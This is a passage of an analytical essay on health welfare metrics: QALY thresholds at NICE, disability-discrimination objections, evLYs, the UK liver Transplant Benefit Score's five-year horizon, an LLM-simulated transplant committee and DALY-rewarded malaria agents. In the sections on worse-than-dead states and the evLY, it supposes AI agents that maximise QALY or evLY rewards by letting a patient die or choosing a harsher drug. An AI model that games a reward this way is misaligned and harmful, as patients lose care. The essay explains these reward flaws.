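The amount subtracted represents the health that other patients lose. The health service has a fixed budget, so spending £60,000 on this drug leaves £60,000 less for other care. A negative result is supposed to mean that other people lose more health than the drug's users gain, but this is true only if the threshold matches what the service actually spends to gain a QALY elsewhere. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites an estimate that the service gains 773 QALYs for every £10 million it spends, or one for every £12,936. The health department uses £15,000 per QALY in its own impact assessments. At £12,936, the £60,000 would have gained about 4.6 QALYs elsewhere, so the drug would cause a net loss of 2.6 QALYs.

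The old range came from deliberation when NICE was new, before anyone had such estimates. In *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) object that the increase moved the threshold further from the evidence. They report that it followed pressure from the US government in trade talks and warnings from drug companies that they might take investment out of the UK. They also cite an estimate that if the wider UK–US deal added £1 billion a year to spending on new medicines, the result would be about 4,500 more deaths a year and a loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs. That works out at about £8,300 per QALY, which is more pessimistic than the £13,000 they quote elsewhere. At £13,000, the loss would be about 77,000 QALYs.

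NICE (2025) expected the new range to allow three to five more recommendations a year, on top of about 70. Its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said that the government should decide how much to spend in a tax-funded health service, and that the new thresholds aimed to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy. Setting the thresholds for these reasons is openly a value judgment. If the health service can gain a QALY elsewhere for £13,000, a committee that approves a drug at £35,000 per QALY treats one QALY for the drug's users as worth about 2.7 QALYs for other patients.

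Vallejo-Torres and colleagues would set the threshold at the best estimate of what other patients lose. The number would then be a matter of evidence, but the reason for choosing it would still be ethical, because they start from the premise that the health service exists primarily to improve population health. A government may reasonably want a drug industry too, but the patients who lose out as a result are hard to identify. Someone whose cancer screening happens four months late, for example, has no way of knowing that a threshold contributed to the delay.

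NICE is more explicit about a second departure from equal treatment. It multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when a drug treats a severe condition. It judges severity by how much future health people with the condition lose, and applies the higher weight when they lose at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95% of the QALYs they could otherwise expect. NICE may then approve a drug that reduces the total health of the population, and it gives "an ethical and moral rationale" for doing so. Although this rule gives more weight to treating very ill patients, the best-known complaint about the QALY is that a disability can lower the value of a patient's treatment.

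### Harris's objection

*The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2020) restates the discrimination complaint that the philosopher John Harris made in 1987. Suppose two people have the same fatal illness, and an £80,000 drug would give either of them four more years. One would spend those years in full health. The other has a permanent disability that carries a weight of 0.5 and that the drug doesn't affect.

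```
full health:   4 years × 1.0 = 4 QALYs     £80,000 / 4 = £20,000 per QALY
disability:    4 years × 0.5 = 2 QALYs     £80,000 / 2 = £40,000 per QALY
```

The drug works equally well for both and costs the same. But if someone assessed the two patients separately, the first would fall below NICE's range, and the disability alone would put the second above it. NICE's severity weight wouldn't help, because it depends on the illness and would multiply both results. *Does a patient's health potential affect the social valuation of health services?* gives this its usual name, "double jeopardy". The second patient already has the disadvantage of the impairment, and now has a lower priority for life-saving treatment because of it. The argument that this is unjust also needs the premise that people have an equal claim to go on living, whatever their future health.

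One reply to the charge is that the weights come from people's own choices. Most of us would give up some length of life for better health, so we regard a year in poor health as worth less than a year in full health. But those choices concern a single person's life, and most of the people whom Damschroder and colleagues interviewed about saving lives didn't apply the same reasoning to choices between people.

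A better reply is that NICE appraises a drug for everyone with a condition, rather than choosing between patients like these two. Its committees can exclude a subgroup only if the exclusion is clinically justifiable, ethical and lawful under equality legislation. It is very hard to imagine a committee approving a cancer drug for people who can walk and refusing it to wheelchair users.

This doesn't help when the illness is itself the disability. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease in which boys gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die young. *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* compared two hypothetical treatments for it. The treatment that could also delay death came out as less valuable than the one that only delayed non-fatal progression, even when patients spent the added years in the best health and at the lowest cost the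 model allowed. Three of its authors work for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells Duchenne drugs and so has an interest in the result, but simple arithmetic shows how it can arise. If an added year has a weight of 0.3 and the patient's care costs £30,000 a year, keeping him alive would cost £100,000 per QALY even if the company gave the drug away.

By default, NICE's analyses include the cost of treating the condition during any years a drug adds. Its manual also lets a committee consider a second analysis that leaves out these background care costs, in which the free drug would have a cost per QALY of zero. More evidence about the drug would not settle which analysis to rely on, because the committee has to decide whether the cost of looking after someone should count against keeping him alive.

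Another reply is that drugmakers can lower their prices. In 2019 the National Council on Disability (NCD), a US federal advisory body, reported that it had found enough evidence of discriminatory effects to warrant concern, including limited access to medicines in countries that use QALYs. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American nonprofit that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, answered that the council had wrongly assumed that drugmakers' prices are fair and fixed. At £25,000 per QALY, four added years justify a price of £100,000 for the healthy patient and £50,000 for the disabled one. If the company accepts £50,000, disabled patients get the drug and the health service has money left for others, but if it refuses, disabled patients go without. The strength of ICER's reply therefore depends on how often companies refuse.

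People also disagree about what discrimination is. A rule based on cost per QALY doesn't mention disabled people, so any discrimination would probably be indirect. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines indirect discrimination as disadvantaging a group out of proportion to the benefits for others. On that definition, the uncertainty about the threshold also matters, because refusing a drug is easier to defend if the money would have gained a lot of health elsewhere.

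### Patients' weights and public weights

Someone also has to set weights like the 0.5 in Harris's example. NICE asks patients to describe their health on a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Members of the public judge how good or bad the described states are. NICE has long used weights based on the judgments of about 3,000 people in the UK in 1993. *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK* (Walker, 2026) reports that a new set was published in March 2026, and NICE has said it will adopt it.

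Disabled critics and their allies object to having people without a condition say what it is like. *Disability and Health State Utility Values* compares the practice to interviewing a majority group about the experiences of a minority, which nobody would accept as valid research. A representative sample includes disabled people, but only as a minority. *Moving to Personalized Medicine Requires Personalized Health Plans* notes that people without a disability expect quality of life with it to be lower than people living with it report.

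The difference can be very large. Schneider cites a Swedish study that asked about 45,000 people to value their own current health by the time trade-off. The weights estimated from their answers gave the worst state on the EQ-5D a value of 0.340, about a third as good as full health, while the British public had given the same state −0.594, much worse than being dead. The two sets of weights come from different countries and different times, and people well enough to answer a survey may not be typical of those in very poor health.

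Adaptation is probably part of the explanation. People who become disabled learn new skills, change their plans and find other things to enjoy, while a healthy person imagining paralysis may think mostly about becoming paralysed rather than living with paralysis. If so, the public weights reflect a mistake about what disabled life is like, which patients' weights would correct.

Schneider accepts one argument for the public's weights, which is that taxpayers should have some say in how a publicly funded service spends its money. Another is that patients' weights could make it harder for disabled people to get treatment for the disability itself. Suppose the public gives a disability a weight of 0.5 and people who have it give it 0.8:

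| Treatment | QALYs with the public's weight | QALYs with patients' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Four more years of life with the disability | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Four years free of the disability | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The two rows add up to 4 at any weight, so raising the value of keeping disabled people alive lowers the value of a cure by the same amount. At a weight of 1, Harris's objection would no longer apply, but there would also be no reason to pay for the cure. *Assessing the value of orphan drugs using conventional cost-effectiveness analysis* makes the point about cures and calls it the "disability paradox", and *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* repeats it.

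Adaptation can also hide the harm a condition does. Someone may report a good life partly because he has stopped hoping for things he used to want, and a treatment that made them possible again could be worth a great deal to him. NICE's method doesn't exclude this effect, since patients still describe their own health. *Drug Cost-Effectiveness Assessments Require Standards for Rigor and Inclusion* points out that the EQ-5D covers "usual activities" on a single day. A person whose usual life is very restricted could report no problems with those activities and get a weight close to the maximum, leaving almost no room for treatment to raise it.

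### States scored as worse than dead

The older EQ-5D rates five aspects of health at three levels each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible states. Under the British weights from 1993, 84 of these states fall below zero, meaning worse than dead. Being confined to bed in extreme pain, with no other problems, has a weight of −0.05. Schneider estimates that about one in twenty adults in England lives in a state with a negative weight.

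An ordinary time trade-off can't produce a number below zero, because nobody can give up more years than they have. In a newer protocol that Schneider describes, interviewers therefore add ten healthy years at the start. If a respondent finds ten years of full health followed by ten years in the state as good as eight years of full health alone, she would give up two healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state gets a weight of −2/10, or −0.2. An earlier procedure allowed answers as low as −39, which researchers rescaled so that nothing fell below −1, a limit Schneider considers completely arbitrary. The number of states rated worse than dead also varies a lot by country. It is only 6 of 243 in Japan's weights, compared with 144 in Singapore's.

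Schneider imagines a woman whose health state has a weight of −0.1. A free treatment would let her live another ten years in the same state, and she wants it. The calculation gives 10 × −0.1 = −1 QALY, so the treatment counts as harmful, and an analyst who followed the result would advise against it. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the treatment would have to save the health service more than £20,000 to count as worthwhile. An AI agent that earned one point per QALY would score higher by letting her die.

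Schneider's main argument is about who made the judgment. A respondent who says she would rather be dead than confined to bed is talking about herself, and may be horrified to learn that her answer counts against treating somebody else. Patients can refuse treatment, so if this woman accepts it, she presumably thinks her life is worth living. (Young children and unconscious patients can't choose, but Schneider thinks the question then is what they would have wanted, which a public average doesn't answer.)

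Economists have a good reason to keep negative weights for some purposes. Raising a patient from −0.2 to 0.4 relieves more suffering than raising one from 0 to 0.4, and a scale that stopped at zero would not show the difference. Schneider's proposal allows for this by banning negative weights only when an analyst is valuing extra time alive. But replacing −0.1 with zero would help the woman little. The free treatment would no longer count as harmful, but if it cost even £1, it would still count as spending money for no gain in QALYs.

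### The equal value life year

ICER's response to complaints about life extension was the equal value life year (evLY), which gives every added year the same weight. Healthcare Economist, a blog on health policy, shows where the change comes in by splitting a treatment's benefit into better health during the years a patient would have lived anyway and extra years of survival. With S for years lived, Q for the health-state weight, and 0 and 1 for life without and with the new treatment, the two measures are:

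```
QALYs gained = S0 × (Q1 − Q0) + (S1 − S0) × Q1
evLYs gained = S0 × (Q1 − Q0) + (S1 − S0) × 0.851
```

The first part is the same in both. In the second part, ICER replaces the patient's own weight with 0.851, the average for the US population. For someone who would otherwise die now, four added years give:

| Weight during the four years | QALYs | evLYs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.404 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.404 |
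| 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.404 |

This answers Harris's objection as it applies to added years. It also helps Schneider's patient, whose ten years now count as 8.51 instead of −1.

But the evLY gives no credit for better health during the added years. Suppose two drugs each add four years, but the first has side effects that leave patients at 0.5 while the second leaves them at 0.8. Nearly every patient would want the second drug, but both score 3.404. An AI agent rewarded in evLYs would get the same reward for either, and if it also had to save money, it would choose the first drug even if it were only a dollar cheaper.

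The evLY score can also depend on whether companies deliver an improvement through one drug or two. Suppose one drug adds four years of life at a quality of 0.5, scoring 3.404 evLYs, and becomes standard care. A second drug then raises the quality of those four years from 0.5 to 0.8. Because patients would now have lived those years anyway, the improvement counts, and the second drug scores 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Together the drugs score 4.604, more than four years of full health. A single drug with the same combined effect would score only 3.404. The QALY total is 3.2 in both cases.

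Treatments that don't extend life, such as a cure for blindness, score the same in evLYs as in QALYs. The evLY also doesn't resolve the dispute about whose weights to use, because the first part of its formula still contains them. ICER reports both measures, as Managed Healthcare Executive's *Tuft's Joshua Cohen Talks About Quality-Adjusted Life Years* notes. That seems better than relying on either one. If the harsh drug and the gentle drug tie in evLYs but not in QALYs, a reader can at least see that the evLY omits a difference between them.

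Other economists would keep the measure of survival and change the threshold. *Measuring the Budget Impact of Nondiscriminatory Cost-Effectiveness* describes a method called GRACE, which multiplies the acceptable cost per unit of health by a factor that is 1 for people in perfect health and rises with existing disability. For Harris's second patient, a factor of 2 would cancel the weight of 0.5 if nothing else changed. But the factor comes from data on people's preferences, so it might not be 2.

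### Limits on QALYs in American law

US lawmakers have largely sided with Harris. In 1992 the federal health department rejected Oregon's plan to set priorities for covered services using QALYs, citing possible discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care, an advocacy group, recounts this history in *In Medicare Drug Price Negotiations, Avoid Metrics Steeped in Stigma*.

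The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added two limits. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which the act created, may not do cost-per-QALY research. The health secretary may not deny coverage solely because of research comparing the effectiveness of treatments. The secretary also may not use such research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending the life of someone younger or healthier. PIPC (2026) quoted the limits on the secretary as current law in a comment on a proposed federal drug-pricing scheme. A letter signed by the kidney patients' association AAKP points out that the Inflation Reduction Act contains almost the same wording about extending life. That act lets Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, negotiate some drug prices.

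The health department also addressed the subject in a disability rule that it proposed in 2023 and issued in 2024. The proposal covered measures that discount the value of extending a disabled person's life. PIPC (2023) argued that this was too narrow, because the Affordable Care Act refers to discounting the value of a life because of disability, whether in survival, quality of life or anything else. The evLY passes the proposal's test because it counts every added year equally, but it might fail under PIPC's reading because it still uses the ordinary weights for changes in quality of life. PIPC has also complained that Congress didn't mean to start a search for "loopholes".

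These provisions apply to federal agencies and programmes, or to organizations that receive federal money, and they don't stop ICER from publishing a cost per QALY. QALYs could also affect Medicare through foreign prices. Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026) points out that a proposed US policy would tie what Medicare pays for drugs to prices in other countries, some of which use QALYs to set them. The judgments of 3,000 British people in 1993 might then affect what Medicare pays, although Medicare itself isn't allowed to use QALYs. The US government was also pressing Britain to pay more per QALY.

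### The 2026 study and its critics

Much of this argument has relied on hypothetical patients. In *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) also looked for evidence in published analyses. *Value in Health* published the study in April. In September ISPOR, the professional society that runs the journal, said in *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) that the study found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage people with disabilities.

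Ma and colleagues constructed five scenarios in which a treatment changed quality of life or survival by different amounts for disabled and non-disabled patients. They then searched a Tufts University registry of cost-effectiveness analyses for matching studies of chronic diseases, including rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. They counted a group as disadvantaged if it gained fewer QALYs from treatment or had a higher cost per QALY. In 9 of the 11 published analyses they found, the disabled patients did better by these standards, or the treatment both improved their health and saved money.

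People in worse health often have more to gain from treatment, and larger gains count as more QALYs. This is good evidence against the claim that QALYs always count against disabled people. For example, a patient with severe arthritis whose quality-of-life weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years gains 3 QALYs, while one with mild arthritis whose weight rises from 0.8 to 0.9 over the same period gains 1.

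Ma and colleagues found that differences between the groups in their scenarios came from changes in quality of life and years of survival, and saw no systematic bias in this. Their study doesn't refute Harris's objection, which was about treatments that leave the disability as it is. Critics can accept the finding and still object, because the formula multiplies added years by the quality-of-life weight of the health state in which people live them. The USC Schaeffer Center's *How to Advance the Debate Over QALYs* defines this discrimination as valuing an extra year of life less when it goes to a sicker group.

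The two sides are partly asking different questions. Ma and colleagues asked whether disabled patients gain fewer QALYs across a mixture of treatments, and found that in most of their examples they don't. The critics ask whether the same number of added years counts equally for each patient, which it doesn't when the quality weights differ. Eleven analyses of a few chronic diseases are also a small sample, and Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to the situations they examined. A larger study could separate drugs that improve a disability from drugs that only keep disabled people alive. If it found the same pattern, the nine favourable results for arthritis or diabetes would still do little for a boy with Duchenne whose drug only kept him alive.

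## The United Kingdom's liver allocation score

The people who allocate donated livers routinely choose between named patients, which NICE rarely has to do. The UK's liver transplant list had 815 people on 1 April 2023, and another 1,148 joined over the next 12 months, but only 884 received a liver in that time, according to Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026) in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs the list, has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered many of these livers first.

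The score is a simpler welfare metric than the QALY because it counts time alive without weighting it by health. Its most disputed feature is its time horizon, the point after which outcomes no longer count.

### How the score ranks patients

Under the old system, NHSBT offered a liver first to the local transplant centre, which generally gave it to the sickest suitable patient. Most centres judged sickness by the UKELD score, a fairly simple formula based on blood tests. Now a computer estimates how long each compatible patient on the national list would live with this particular liver and how long without a transplant. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer.

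The score ranks adults and larger children with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and only for livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. These livers are offered first to patients who will die very soon without a transplant and to several smaller groups. Of the livers that reach the scoring stage, one in ten goes instead to people with rarer conditions, in order of waiting time. If the donor died because the heart stopped, the local centre gets the first offer and chooses the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 2,389 livers transplanted into patients selected by the score.

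Two statistical models produce the estimates. The first predicts how long after joining the list a patient will die or be removed for being too ill. The second predicts how long after the transplant the patient will die or the new liver will fail, whichever comes first. A patient whose new liver fails after a year, but who survives with another one, therefore counts as lost after a year. Both models stop at five years.

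Published accounts differ on what the score subtracts from what. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, write that the algorithm predicts each patient's likelihood of surviving five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, refers to "five year survival", which could mean either a chance or a length of time. Slides that NHSBT prepared for hospital staff before the launch, NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, settle the question. The score is the area between two survival curves:

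```
score = area under the survival curve with this liver, over 5 years
      − area under the survival curve without a transplant, over 5 years
```

A survival curve shows the share of similar patients who would still be alive on each day. If 90% would be alive on day 400, that day adds 0.9 to the area under the curve, and the total over five years is the average number of days lived in that period. The score is therefore in days, with a maximum of about 1,826. The slides give example patients with scores of about 690 and 304, which are too large to be differences between two probabilities.

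The two readings can rank patients very differently. Suppose one patient would die within a month without a transplant and another after four years, and their prospects with a new liver are the same. Neither would live five years without a transplant, so a transplant raises their chances of surviving five years equally. But if the measure is days of life gained, the first patient gains almost four years more than the second.

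### Why older patients score higher

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) modelled how the score varies with age. They took the ages and blood results of patients whom the transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023, and filled in the score's other inputs with representative synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. Older and younger patients were equally ill by the usual measures, with a median UKELD score of 56 in both groups, but their benefit scores were far apart:

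| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Predicted days alive without one | 263 | 861 |
| First row minus second | 1,336 | 712 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows don't match exactly because the median of a set of differences isn't the difference between two medians. Subtracting the medians puts the older group 624 days ahead. Only 26 of those days come from survival after a transplant, and the other 598 come from the prediction that younger patients would live longer without one.

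The first row is so even because of the five-year limit. A recipient who lives six more years and one who lives fifty both count as living five. Most recipients in either group survive that long, so nearly everyone starts with about the same number of days, and the ranking depends on how many days the formula subtracts. It subtracts more from younger patients and does not count the decades after year five.

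Attia and colleagues found that an older patient with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to make an offer likely. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to do so. The allocation systems in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries did not prioritise patients by age in this way.

An invented pair of patients shows what a longer horizon would do. A woman of 65 would die in nine months without a transplant and live 12 years with one. A man of 30 would die in two and a half years without a transplant and live 35 years with one. Treating these lifespans as certain, the years each would gain are:

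| Horizon | Woman of 65 | Man of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 |
| 10 years | 10 − 0.75 = 9.25 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 |
| 20 years | 12 − 0.75 = 11.25 | 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 |
| No limit | 12 − 0.75 = 11.25 | 35 − 2.5 = 32.5 |

The woman gets the liver if the horizon is five years, but the man gets it if the horizon is 20 years. The woman still gets it with a ten-year horizon, because both patients would still be alive at the end of it. The order changes only at 13.75 years, some time after the woman's death. Real survival curves separate more gradually, but extending the score's horizon modestly might still help younger patients much less than they would expect.

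A time horizon is an extreme form of discounting. The liver score counts each day of the first five years in full and gives later days no weight. If it instead discounted future years at 3% a year, as the first DALYs did, the man would gain about 19 discounted years and the woman about 9, so he would come first.

Choosing a longer horizon would also be a value judgment. With no limit, the man's claim is almost three times the woman's, and a service that ranked people this way would often pass over patients in their sixties. Some people would accept that because the woman has already lived 35 years longer. Others think everyone has an equal claim to go on living, a premise of Harris's objection to the QALY, and might reject any ranking by remaining years.

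### A horizon chosen for its data

NHSBT consulted patient groups on the proposal in 2014 and 2015, and its Liver Advisory Group approved the scheme in principle in May 2015. That year one patient group objected to capping survival at five years, in a response that Narayanan and colleagues quote at length. The group warned that the cap would underestimate what younger patients gain, and that the model didn't account for how many more years are lost when a young person dies. It added that a long wait particularly harms people who haven't yet had the chance to build a career or a family.

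The scheme went ahead with the five-year limit. The developers later explained that they chose it because data for that period "were readily available", while longer follow-up was not. Schroeder's David similarly discounted at 3% because the textbook did. The score gives no value to a patient's sixth year, though the developers seem to have had no view on whether that year matters.

The lack of data was a difficulty, though perhaps not a decisive one. NHSBT struggled to find enough data to cover even five years in the waiting-list model, since few patients are still waiting after two years. When it revised the models, its statisticians consulted other registries and estimated the rest of the curve. They could have extended the post-transplant curve in a similar way, perhaps using ordinary life tables. A 20-year estimate made this way would be uncertain, but stopping at five years also involves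 an assumption about later years.

An algorithm's target variable is the quantity it predicts or optimizes. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) set up a working group in 2013 and asked for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration, according to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The target variable is survival gained within five years, which is a poor substitute for the second aim when patients differ greatly in age. Narayanan and colleagues complain that public discussion of such systems concentrates on the inputs, when the target often matters more for fairness. The allocation policy lists 16 facts about the recipient and six about the donor, starting with the recipient's age, which a reader could easily guess counts in favour of the young.

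*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a better-known mismatch, in American software that picked out patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted their future medical costs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. While the American developers predicted the wrong quantity, NHSBT predicted a suitable one, time alive, but over too short a period.

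NHSBT's own tests gave an early sign of how little the second model contributed. Before the launch, its statisticians simulated what would have happened to 1,287 people who registered for a transplant in 2013 under different rules:

| Rule | Died or became too ill | Total patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Shortest survival without a transplant first | 48 | 5,187 |
| Longest survival after a transplant first | 95 | 4,779 |
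| Largest difference first (the score) | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by need alone prevented as many deaths as the score and achieved 89% of its gain in patient-years. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm mostly assesses need, even though NHSBT adopted it partly to take account of survival after transplant. The simulation also couldn't show how many years of life were lost because of the score's limit. The best rule gave an average of 4.1 years per patient, which suggests that the simulation also stopped counting patient-years at around five years. If so, it gave no weight to the young man's later decades, just as the score did.

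### Errors about cancer and hospital patients

Narayanan and colleagues report that for most of the scheme's first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score. The waiting-list model expected a patient with cancer to live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, so nobody could see this by reading either set of coefficients. Researchers found it only by comparing simulated patients with and without cancer.

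The choice of reference year, described in the 2021 methods paper, is probably part of the explanation. The models let the risk of death vary by the year a patient registered, and the formula treated all new patients as if they had registered in the earliest year of the data. For patients without cancer this was 2006, when the estimated risk was higher than in any later year. For patients with cancer it was 2009, and those who registered in 2011 had about 2.6 times the estimated risk of the 2009 group. The score therefore used an unusually high-risk year for patients without cancer and a fairly low-risk year for patients with cancer. These estimates were imprecise, since the cancer model rested on only 660 patients, but this seemingly technical choice could easily have decided who got a liver.

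NHSBT's monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were getting few liver offers, and the advisory group agreed to a review in November 2019. The updated models came into use in October 2022. In the methods paper's version, patients without cancer who were in hospital had only about half the estimated risk of similar patients at home. This odd result may have arisen because the sickest people in hospital received livers quickly and so left the data before they could die, a bias the statisticians had tried to correct. NHSBT set the factor for being in hospital to zero in May 2023.

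Narayanan and colleagues compare the cancer result with an older model that rated pneumonia patients as lower risk if they had asthma. The pattern in that data was real, but only because hospitals sent asthma patients to intensive care.

These were errors of fact, and a longer horizon would not have corrected them. Some of the age gap could also come from factual errors. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. If the model overestimates how long young people can wait, it would wrongly push them down the list even with a 20-year horizon.

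### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The case for the score is that fewer people died waiting for a liver. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared registry data from before and after the change. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after transplant was no worse. Several of the researchers had helped develop or run the scheme, so they knew it well but had a stake in the result.

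The scheme also equalised death rates on the waiting list across age groups, as Attia and colleagues acknowledge. It did this by moving livers from younger to older patients, so older patients had presumably been dying on the list more often. Someone who thinks a transplant service should above all prevent deaths among those waiting could regard the same age gap as a success.

It is less clear that the score caused the fall in deaths. NHSBT began sharing livers nationally when it started using the score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that either this change or a better measure of need explains the fall. The later figures are also mixed. In the yearly groups since 2018, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. The pandemic disrupted part of this period.

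The dispute became public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had learned by accident that an algorithm would determine her place in the queue. Her doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill.

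NHSBT also responded to Trivedi's claim that nobody under 40 could get a liver through the score. It said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received one that way and another 285 had received a liver by other routes. These figures disprove the claim, but they don't establish that young patients had a fair chance. That would require comparing the 133 with the number who would have received a liver under another rule.

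The other routes aren't always as good, either, because the liver may come from a donor whose heart had stopped. According to NHSBT's allocation policy, this roughly doubles the risk that the transplanted liver will fail. A young patient who scores too low for a national offer may have to hope that the local centre accepts one of these livers.

### The review and what has changed

NHSBT began a review of the scheme in 2024. Seven patient organisations submitted a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), the following April. They asked NHSBT to put more emphasis on life gained after year five, since longer-term data now existed, to publish the calculation in a form patients could understand, and to take account of quality of life on the waiting list. One patient, who had waited more than three years, described being too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa.

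The score treats a day like that as equal to a day in good health. A quality weight would change this, and it would help patients with long waits. If the invented woman and man both had a weight of 0.4 while waiting and would be in full health after a transplant, their five-year gains would be:

```
woman of 65:   5 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 4.7
man of 30:     5 − 2.5 × 0.4  = 4.0
```

Her lead would shrink from 1.75 years to 0.7 without any change to the horizon.

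NHSBT's reviewers seem to have preferred a different solution. According to PSC Support's *NLOS* response of September 2025, the reviewers' draft report recommended a score based on need, which could include quality of life and clinical facts beyond UKELD but would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed a simpler design, a tool for calculating a patient's score, and an appeals process. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease usually diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, welcomed most of this but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

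A score based on need would remove the bias caused by the cap, but it would not count the later years that the patient organisations wanted included. On UKELD alone, the typical older and younger patients in Edinburgh would both score 56. The man of 30 would no longer rank lower because he could wait longer, but his extra decades would still not count in his favour. This is a defensible view of fairness, but it differs from the working group's original aim in 2013, which was to maximize survival.

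The proposals haven't yet replaced the score. An allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks patients by it. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. In July 2026 Mehew and colleagues, two of whom are NHSBT statisticians, still described the benefit score as part of the current scheme.

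### A simulated selection committee

A hospital committee must approve patients before they can join the transplant waiting list. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* summarizes a 2026 study in which Toronto researchers simulated such a committee with language models. Each model acted as one member of a transplant team, such as the surgeon, liver specialist, cardiologist or social worker, and together they accepted or declined each candidate.

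The researchers used a database of about 8,400 liver transplant candidates from 2004 to 2023. They examined what happened to those who received a transplant and added simulated patients, some with conditions that rule a transplant out. The committee correctly identified 98% of the patients who should not get a transplant. Its predictions of whether a transplant would bring a survival benefit were 92% accurate at six months and 95% accurate at one year. Most of its mistakes involved cancer or complicated medical histories.

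The researchers present the system as a way to make decisions more objective, because human committees vary and can be biased. It may well be more consistent. But they scored it on survival at six months and one year, a much shorter horizon than the liver score's five years. This outcome also seems to measure something other than benefit. According to the summary, an acceptance counts as wrong if the patient died within that period after the transplant, but nobody can observe how long the same patient would have lived without one.

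High accuracy on this test is also easier to reach than it sounds. In the UK about 85% of recipients live at least five years, and if the patients in the database did nearly as well, a committee that accepted every patient would usually have been right. A social worker on a real committee might care whether a patient could return to work or raise a child, but the simulated social worker could improve the committee's score by considering this only if it helped predict survival. Accepting a patient who died 13 months after the operation counted as correct, just as accepting one who lived for decades did.

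## Malaria control agents rewarded for averting DALYs

The liver score and the simulated committee count survival but ignore illness. Researchers at IBM's African laboratory and the University of Oxford used a measure that includes both when they had software agents plan malaria control. *Novel Exploration Techniques (NETs) for Malaria Policy Interventions* (Bent, Remy and colleagues, 2017) scores each plan by its cost per DALY averted. It also gives the reward function, so anyone can work out how much a death at each age counted.

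### Three agents and a simulated district

The agents planned malaria control for Rachuonyo South, a highland district in western Kenya where health workers hand out insecticide-treated bed nets and spray the insides of houses. An agent chose what percentage of people to cover with nets and what percentage to cover with spraying. A program called OpenMalaria then simulated five years of infection, illness and death in the population. The agent received one score at the end and tried another pair of percentages. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to play slot machines to find out which one pays best.

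A simulation of 100,000 people took days to run, so the agents couldn't test every policy. Each agent could run 512 simulations, in eight batches of 64, and each chose policies to test in a different way. One fitted a smooth surface to the results so far and tested policies that might be very good or very bad. Another, a genetic algorithm, made new policies by combining pairs of good ones and adding random changes. The last trained a neural network to favour policies that had scored well, while still trying some at random.

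All three looked for the lowest value of the same ratio:

```
cost per DALY averted = (cost of nets and spraying − savings on hospital care) / DALYs averted
```

The savings and the averted DALYs are relative to the same district with no nets or spraying. A net costs $8.52 and spraying costs $0.73 per person covered.

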